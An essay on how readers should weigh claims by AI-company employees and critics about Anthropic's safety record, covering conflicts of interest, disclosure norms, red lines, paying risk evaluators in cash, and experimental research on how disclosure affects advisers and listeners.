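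Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A layperson today can't check a forecast of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone standing in the right place on the day will be able to. Outsiders can check employees' forecasts about their company in the same way, after a shorter wait.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is skeptical that laypeople can reliably reach better-justified judgments in this way, and equally skeptical that they can settle technical questions for themselves. This objection is serious when the question is whether a safeguard will hold against a superhuman AI, but weaker when it is whether a company kept a promise, since checking that usually takes patience more than expertise.

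### Which claims need the largest discount?

Employees' inside knowledge makes some of their claims much more reliable than others. Arguments that readers can check need the smallest discount. When Karnofsky wrote that scaling policies had included escape clauses from the start, readers could check the old documents. They needed to be wary only of what he might have left out, such as how narrow Anthropic's own clauses were.

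Employees have the most to offer when they report internal facts. No outsider could have supplied Drake Thomas's statement that there was no secret version of the RSP defining "commitment." A specific, firsthand report like this deserves only a modest discount, partly because a colleague could expose a lie. It still deserves some discount, because McCandlish's account of the non-disparagement agreements was also specific, and part of it was wrong. It helps to ask how the speaker knows. A vague claim to have private information that would change the reader's mind deserves much less weight.

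Predictions of what the company will do need a larger discount. Staff may know what their leaders intend today, but the leaders may not know what they will do once a promise becomes hard to keep. The RSP is the obvious example. Employees' predictions about their own conduct have the same weakness. The employee who cited private information against Samin also said they kept a written list of red lines that would make them quit. A commenter asked whether the employee's staying implied that the leaders had never lied about anything substantial. It would be some evidence of that, but only if the commenter knew what the lines were and could count on the employee to notice a breach and then leave.

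Verdicts on the company's overall worth need the largest discount. The same employee wrote that working at Anthropic, even outside safety roles, is a great way to contribute to AI safety. Whether that is true depends on how dangerous AI is, what rivals would have done without Anthropic, and whether a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful or just speeds up the race. Working at Anthropic helps only a little in answering these questions, while money, friendship and self-respect all give an employee reasons to judge the company favorably. One commenter suggested that the real disagreement is about the probability of catastrophe, because people who think it is high reject compromises that look sensible to people who think it is low. If so, an employee's verdict may be better evidence of the employee's estimate of that probability than of Anthropic's worth.

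### Statements that cost the speaker something

A statement is more credible when it goes against the speaker's own interests. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a clear case. He announced it in a post warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Employees there must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and Mills reports that Coxon left after four. Coxon could tell people who suspect such warnings of being advertisements for the technology's power that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

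The sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, and four months is not long to learn how a company works. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, although a warning about the whole industry is unlikely to increase its value. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future.

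People on both sides have since argued about what Coxon meant. Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Dario Amodei told an interviewer that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Amodei's description had some basis in what Coxon told Mills, but Coxon knows his own concerns better than Amodei does.

Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon may be more informative than the resignation. By then he led alignment science at Anthropic, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A warning that AI is dangerous doesn't always go against an Anthropic employee's interest, since the company's reputation depends on taking the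 danger seriously. Admitting that the company has no plan is harder to explain by self-interest. Hubinger has also been at Anthropic for years and had defended its policy in public.

Companies can make sacrifices too. On 21 October 2026, Amodei listed nine that he said Anthropic had made for safety in the past year, in reply to nine criticisms of the company posted by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the list included the delayed release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models. The company had them in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thought this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also cited strict safeguards against biological weapons, support for California's AI safety law (SB 53),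 and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control.

Actions like these are better evidence than assurances, because a company that cared only about revenue would be less likely to take them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, not all of them obvious to the public. If the company would have had to delay a model anyway, the delay is little evidence of its motives. Some of the choices may also have offset part of their cost by improving the company's reputation with customers and recruits.

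Amodei and Calvin each chose what to list, so both lists are filtered evidence. Calvin's included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the weakening of the RSP, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Each man found nine examples, but the equal counts don't show how the two sets balance. Reading both lists is far better than reading either alone, but neither would include a safety measure that Anthropic privately rejected as too expensive, unless Calvin had heard of it.

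Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's nine points better, including the draft bill. He defended most of the rest as ordinary business or necessary flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic's example influences the industry much more if the company is at the frontier. The list therefore supports the conclusion that Anthropic will give up some revenue and some of its lead for safety. It is not much evidence that Anthropic would give up its place at the frontier, which Amodei's strategy gives it a reason to keep.

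### The biases of critics

Critics have interests too. Some have built a reputation or an organization on warning about AI companies, and would find it awkward to say that one of them had behaved well. Goldman notes that research communities may exaggerate their findings to attract funding. Advocacy groups face similar temptations. In the thread about Samin's post, the commenter with OpenAI shares complained that it was hard to tell Samin's evidence from his inferences, and that calling a company "untrustworthy" means little without saying compared to what. Samin answered that a description can be blunt and still accurate, and asked for specific errors. He had a fair point, but a critic can be selective about which true accusations to list, just as a defender can be about good deeds.

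Some critics are competitors or near-competitors. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), published around the time of Anthropic's stock market listing, accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Its signers include Igor Babuschkin, who runs River AI and cofounded xAI, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon of Extropic. People who run other AI companies may gain if customers, recruits or regulators think less of Anthropic. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei made a similar complaint, accusing rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, though he is not a neutral judge of his rivals.

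The rivals are a small minority of the signers, most of whom are academics, writers and campaigners with no obvious financial stake. But few of the signers are likely to have much inside knowledge of Anthropic, and they all signed the same text, so their signatures are no more independent than comments from ten colleagues who read the same memo. The range of opinion among them is stronger evidence, since the list includes both Verdon, who champions faster AI development, and the founder of PauseAI, which wants to halt it. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two camps have opposite reasons to dislike a company that builds frontier AI while calling for regulation.

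A committed critic's statements can be discounted in the same way as a loyal employee's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a critic would attack an unsound policy with probability 0.95 and a sound one with probability 0.80. A reader who starts at even odds would then put the probability that the policy is sound at 0.46 after an attack, and at 0.80 if the critic examined the policy and didn't attack it. Habryka's remark that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him, and Mowshowitz's acceptance that Anthropic's choices were costly, therefore deserve more weight than similar praise from a colleague, since neither man had much reason to flatter the company.

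## What should employees disclose, and does disclosure help?

Readers can allow for a speaker's interests only if they know what those interests are. People in these debates have proposed norms ranging from disclosing an interest at the top of a comment to refusing shares worth millions of dollars. The less demanding norms leave the conflict of interest in place and rely on readers to correct for it, which people in experiments often do badly.

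### Stating employers and money

The mildest norm is for employees to say who they work for and what money they have at stake. Karnofsky made this kind of disclosure on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. He disclosed his wife's position at Anthropic, her earlier job at OpenAI, and her non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, which did not cover her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict, and that he might decide it should keep him from working on AI safety standards at all.

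After a complaint about one of his posts, Karnofsky added a note that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic, which he had expected readers to assume, and equity in OpenAI, which he said he should have mentioned before. He declined to give an amount because he didn't think readers needed one. Today the fifth of her Anthropic shares that she hasn't pledged would be worth about $4 billion, which "significant" understates. Ordinary employees have better reasons to keep their finances private, and a rough statement such as "most of my savings are in company stock" would tell readers nearly everything they need.

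Asking for this information can be awkward. Another commenter asked how much of Anthropic belonged to Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law, and said that if their own family stood to make billions from an AI company, it would certainly affect their opinions. A moderator called the comment unnecessarily sarcastic and issued a warning. The question was relevant, though, and if speakers volunteered this information, nobody would have to risk being rude by asking.

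Karnofsky also warned against reading too much into his marriage. More than once, he had seen people wrongly conclude from it that he agreed with Anthropic on some issue or approved of someone taking a job there. He did not claim that the conflict had no effect on his views. His warning is fair, because a conflict of interest is a reason to discount what someone says in a company's favor, but it doesn't reliably show what they think.

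People disagree about how far back disclosure should reach. In a LessWrong thread under a post about power-seeking, some commenters wanted to discuss the author's past work at an AI company. One argued that it can matter what kind of person survives an organization's selection process. Another agreed that this was informative, but said that having only ever worked at nonprofits was informative too and that there would be no clear place to stop. This commenter wanted to limit disclosure to current, relevant conflicts. The first commenter conceded that ever-growing disclaimers have real drawbacks and that this shouldn't become a permanent norm, but still thought voluntary disclosure could be good.

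A rule requiring disclosure of current interests would also cover many former employees, because people who leave a company often keep their shares. Jacob Coxon's OpenAI equity is a current interest even though he no longer works there. The rule would miss a former employee who had sold all their shares but whose closest friends still worked at the company.

### Review and contracts

Readers might also want to know whether an employer influenced what they are reading. One forum commenter wanted organizations to publish their policies on whether staff must clear their opinions with management, so that donors could weigh those opinions accordingly. When the commenter raised this with Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, the reply was that people could link to the existing comments on the subject, but that an official policy would take a lot of work to write. An AI company that already has press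 rules should find it easier to publish a short summary of them.

Individual employees can supply some of this themselves. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) told readers that he spoke only for himself and that he had shown the post to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it. That is more than most authors say, but the disclosure would have been more useful if he had also said whether anyone asked for changes.

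The disclaimer "speaking only for myself" also has limits. One contributor to a discussion of such disclaimers pointed out that an organization would be unhappy if a staff member harshly criticized one of its partners, even if they added that the views were personal. Readers learn from the disclaimer that the employer didn't dictate the comment, but they still don't know how free the employee felt to write a different one.

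A speaker could also say whether they have signed a non-disparagement agreement. This would be easy at Anthropic, which has said that people bound by one may disclose it. But a company can have other kinds of leverage. In 2024 OpenAI was asked whether it would give up any power to block employees who raised concerns publicly from selling their shares in private sales. It answered only that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity. An employee who truthfully said they hadn't signed a non-disparagement agreement might still have had a reason to keep quiet.

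### "Committed" or "intending"

Some of the trouble over the RSP came from employees' wording. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic's staff to stop saying the company is "committed" to things it can back out of, and to say "intending" instead. Drake Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", which Mowshowitz rejected. Another commenter preferred "Anthropic's policy is to do X", because publicly adopting a policy means more than stating an intention but doesn't imply that the policy can never change.

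The last suggestion seems best. A recruit who hears that Anthropic's policy is to pause is more likely to ask who can change the policy than one who hears that Anthropic is committed to pausing. Thomas's phrase is accurate, but it helps only listeners who already know how easily the board can amend the document. "Intending" is slightly too weak, since Anthropic can't drop a published policy as quietly as a person can drop a plan.

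Weaker wording does give critics less to hold a company to. Mowshowitz himself says that the old commitments worked partly because people would be angry if Anthropic broke them. But an employee who can't bind the company shouldn't use the language of commitment to win an argument.

### Saying what would make one quit

An employee can also say in advance what would make them leave. One Anthropic employee has a written list of red lines and has made some of it public. It includes a severe or willful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it. They would also leave if they lost trust in the leaders' integrity or came to think Anthropic was bad for the world.

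When version 3 of the RSP appeared, a critic asked why it didn't count as a violation. The employee answered that updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions, and that version 3 was a better response to the situation than its predecessors. They gave examples of what would count:

- going ahead because a model adds little to existing risks, without approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust
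- breaking the promises to delay that apply when Anthropic is in the lead
- putting knowingly misleading content in a Risk Report
- blacking out too much of a Risk Report before outside reviewers see it
- retaliating against someone who reports a breach.

Another critic replied that most people had understood the old promise as "we won't do this", not as "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". Anthropic could easily have corrected them, and the critic thought its failure to do so met the employee's condition about misleading the public.

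The employee is right that Anthropic followed its amendment procedure. But a red line that moves whenever the company rewrites its policy can't reassure someone who is worried about the rewriting. A red line based on conduct, such as training a model with a specified dangerous ability before specified protections are ready, would still apply after the policy changed.

Publishing a list also has drawbacks for the employee, because leaders learn how far they can go without losing that person and critics will argue over the wording. This employee doubted that more public engagement would be a good use of their time. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky has a document setting out when he would think a unilateral pause was a good idea. Writing this down may keep him honest with himself, but readers can't hold him to it unless they can see it. aysja, a LessWrong user who has criticized several companies'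 safety policies, asks the companies themselves to state exactly what would make them stop building potentially lethal systems.

### Giving up the equity

None of these norms removes the speaker's financial interest. Adam Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, proposed removing it for the people who judge whether models are safe. AI companies pay nearly all their staff, including these evaluators, partly in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Evaluators therefore stand to lose a great deal of money by reporting that a model is unsafe.

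Commenters under *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argued about the cost. One estimated that the large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, and that replacing the equity with cash for a thousand of them would cost about $600 million a year. Another replied that only a small fraction of the staff evaluate risks. At the same rate, replacing the equity of fifty evaluators would cost $30 million a year, which is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

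Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Leaders have more say over releasing a model than any tester, and far more stock. A strict boundary would also discourage people from moving into evaluation from other jobs. One commenter suggested "windfall equity" that would pay out only if AI was safely and massively improving the world. If the payout didn't depend on how the company did, an evaluator could call for a halt without giving it up. But someone would have to judge whether the condition had been met, possibly many years later.

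Scholl was also the commenter who asked Carlsmith why he was taking equity. In his reply, Carlsmith separated his own choice from the question of what the general norm should be. He distinguished several policies. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay comparable. Failing that, it could pay safety staff much less than their colleagues, which would push researchers who care about money toward making models more capable. Or the company could change nothing, and other people could press safety staff to take very large pay cuts voluntarily.

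Paying safety staff an equivalent amount in cash looks like the best of these options, because it removes most of the financial conflict without penalizing anyone for choosing safety work. Informal pressure would tend to sway the people who care least about money, so it would work worst on those who most need it.

Some people argue that evaluators should keep their equity, because a call to halt is more persuasive when it costs the speaker money. Colleagues might also respect a costly decision more if it came from someone who shared the loss. aysja thought this was backwards, because a company should act on an evaluator's estimate of the risk regardless of how much money the evaluator loses by voicing it. The commenter who had raised the argument agreed but didn't expect companies to work that well. That commenter still favored paying evaluators in cash.

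In the thread under Carlsmith's post, one participant thought equity might help inside a company, where a colleague can say that everyone in the room will lose money together. Outsiders struggle to tell what is in the company's interest, and many already dismiss warnings of extinction as good for business, so for them it is better if the speaker has no stake. Equity can only weaken a defense of the company, whatever its effect on warnings. The employee who doubted that equity affected their judgment had considered committing all of it to charity, mainly so that outsiders could see that one employee was free of this particular bias.

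### What happens when advisers disclose

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can leave listeners worse off. In their experiment, detailed in Cain's dissertation of the same title, 147 students played a game with jars of coins. Some saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, then guessed how much money it held. Others examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser to read.

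In all three groups, guessers earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and in one of these, guessers saw this disclosed in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess | Average size of error |
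|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest raised the average suggestion by $4.00. Guessers discounted the suggestions by only about $2.70 more than when the conflict was not disclosed, and that difference was not statistically significant. Their errors grew, and their average earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round.

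The researchers suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected guessers to discount their advice, and raised it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. An employee who opens with "I work at Anthropic and own shares" could feel just as free to argue one side.

In the coin game, students generally underestimated how much was in the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered and so further off. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, using local house prices. On average, advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict of interest, $236,000 when they had a hidden one and $255,000 when they had a disclosed one. A later replication also found that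 disclosure made advisers exaggerate more, but that it had little or no effect on the accuracy of the people they advised. In the two sets of results combined, disclosure still cost those people money.

Other experiments have found that disclosure makes advisers more honest, but *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, listeners often learned after a round that the adviser had given a figure outside the possible range. In another, the system automatically punished bad advisers whenever a listener chose to impose a penalty. Cain and Banker think real conflicts mostly produce unintentional bias in gray areas, where nobody can prove that the advice was dishonest. Employees' early statements about the RSP fit that description. Critics could dispute these statements in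 2023, but couldn't show that the statements were wrong until Anthropic changed the policy.

### How readers respond

Disclosure can even make a speaker more persuasive. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a study of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men that they had prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted a bias toward surgery, 71% of patients chose it, against 26% when the surgeon didn't. Surgeons who admitted a bias may have differed from the rest in other ways, but in a randomized experiment with an actor playing the surgeon, the figures were still 74% and 65%, and the admission made the surgeon seem more expert.

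Sah and her colleagues found something similar with blog posts, which are closer to forum comments. Readers trusted a blogger more when the post disclosed a conflict of interest, because they took the disclosure as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant. "I work at Anthropic" likewise signals both expertise and a conflict of interest. Readers are right to give the expertise some weight, but they may overlook the conflict.

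People may also overreact to disclosure. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, randomly assigned hospital clinicians to read one of two descriptions of a fictional antidepressant study. Those who read that the lead researcher had several conflicts rated the study about 31% less credible. Some discount was sensible, but this result doesn't show whether 31% was too much. *'You feel like you've been duped'*, a study of how British health professionals declare their interests, cites clearer evidence of overreaction from some experiments in which trust fell even when the adviser's interests matched the client's and the advice was good.

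Who makes the disclosure also matters. In a dice experiment that Sah describes, advisers earned a reward if people chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers disclosed this themselves, 84% of people followed the bad advice, partly because they felt uncomfortable depriving the adviser of the reward. When a third party disclosed it, 52% did, although people trusted the advice about equally either way. Forum readers feel less of this pressure than people facing an adviser, but a label on an employee's profile would avoid it altogether and spare employees from repeating the disclaimer.

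Another remedy is to put biased and unbiased advice side by side. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that explicitly contrasting the two helped people discount the biased advice properly. A forum could link an employee's defense of a new policy to an assessment by a knowledgeable person with no stake in the company, if it could find one.

### When advisers can avoid the conflict

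Disclosure helps more when advisers can choose whether to have a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped other people estimate the number of filled dots in a large grid. When advisers couldn't avoid a conflict, disclosure again made their advice more biased. They overstated the number by an average of 92 dots with disclosure, compared with 29 without it.

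In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate or $10 if it was far too high. Without disclosure, 63% chose the $10 deal, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they knew they would have to disclose their choice, only 33% did. The share of people who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%.

Voluntary disclosure worked about as well in a third experiment. All 65 advisers who turned down the conflict when disclosure was optional disclosed that they had done so. Those who said nothing seemed less trustworthy, but the experimenters had pointed out their silence to the other person. On a forum, readers may not notice that a commenter hasn't mentioned their shares. Sah and Loewenstein give the example of films that studios don't show to critics before release, which earn more than films with bad reviews because some filmgoers don't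 realize what the missing reviews imply.

Anthropic's employees have to take a salary from the company, but in principle they could decline its stock. Far fewer would turn down $10 million than turned down a chance at an extra $5, so a disclosure norm alone probably wouldn't persuade many to decline. If Anthropic offered its risk evaluators cash of equal value instead, refusing the shares would cost them much less, and those who refused would have good reason to tell their readers.
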